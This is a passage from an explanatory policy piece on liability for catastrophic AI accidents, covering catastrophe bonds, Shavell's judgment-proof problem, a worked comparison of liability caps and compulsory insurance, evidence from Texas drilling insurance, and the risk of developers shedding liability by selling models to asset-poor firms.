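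The likely buyers are hedge funds, funds that specialize in insurance risks, and other large institutions. They would want a high return, partly because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares. Some might offset this by betting against those shares. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year on average and would demand 10 to 14 percent in return. Part of the payment would depend on an independent safety rating, so a careless developer would pay more.

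If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half a percent of a $100 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same prices, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, which a large technology company could afford but many startups could not.

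### Does liability beyond a company's assets change its behavior?

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard answer in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which showed that liability beyond a company's assets does not make it more careful. His example was a utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Weil agrees that judgments above a company's liquidation value "deter nothing", so he now wants compulsory insurance as well. He also supports making developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes, as reactor owners do.

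The remaining question is whether a cap helps once the law requires insurance. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and a new safeguard would halve that chance, saving the public an expected $500 million a year. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the developer under three laws, if the insurer can see the safeguard and lowers the premium to match the reduced risk.

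| Developer's assets | Unlimited liability, no insurance | $20 billion cap, $20 billion of insurance | Unlimited liability, $20 billion of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $100 million | $125 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $100 million | $350 million |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $500 million |

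Without insurance, the developer with $5 billion can lose only that sum, so halving the risk saves it 0.5 percent of $5 billion, or $25 million. With the cap and compulsory insurance, halving the risk lowers its premium by 0.5 percent of $20 billion, or $100 million. A capped scheme with insurance therefore deters a developer more than unlimited liability without insurance when the required insurance exceeds the developer's assets, but it deters richer developers less.

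The last column shows that the benefit comes from the insurance, not the cap. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but an insurer can limit its own exposure by writing a policy with a $20 billion limit. A liability cap is necessary to limit insurers' exposure only if the law requires developers to insure everything they might owe.

These figures assume that the insurer notices the safeguard. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance generally makes people less careful if insurers cannot observe what they do. Under the capped scheme, a developer whose premium stayed the same would gain nothing from the safeguard, because the insurer would pay the whole $20 billion. Under unlimited liability, the developer would still have its own assets at stake in a $100 billion accident.

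Strict liability without insurance can give a poor developer less reason to be careful than negligence does. If the safeguard costs $40 million a year, the developer with $5 billion would not buy it under strict liability, where it would save an expected $25 million a year. Under a negligence rule, if courts considered the safeguard necessary, the developer would buy it, because doing so would free it from liability and save an expected $50 million a year. Negligence loses this advantage if courts do not know which safeguards to require, as Weil expects with frontier AI. Still, the possibility that strict liability would weaken incentives is another reason to add an insurance requirement to the Future of Life Institute's bill.

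The Texas oil and gas industry provides good evidence that insurance requirements can change behavior. In 2001 the state began requiring drillers to buy insurance against damages beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then did much less environmental damage and produced less. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small firms' violations of water protection rules fell, and the firms with the worst records left the market. Large drillers' violations hardly changed, as the theory would predict if they already had enough to lose. However, insurers could use the drillers' safety records, whereas an AI insurer would often have to judge a new model with no track record.

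Companies can also avoid liability by selling the assets that might cause it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue oil and gas wells were especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer could similarly sell a risky model to a company with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only companies that have carried out a very large training run and develop, maintain or control a frontier model. A buyer that had never carried out such a run would be exempt. A seller that had given up its only frontier model might argue that the bill no longer covered it either, which could leave victims with nobody to sue under the bill.
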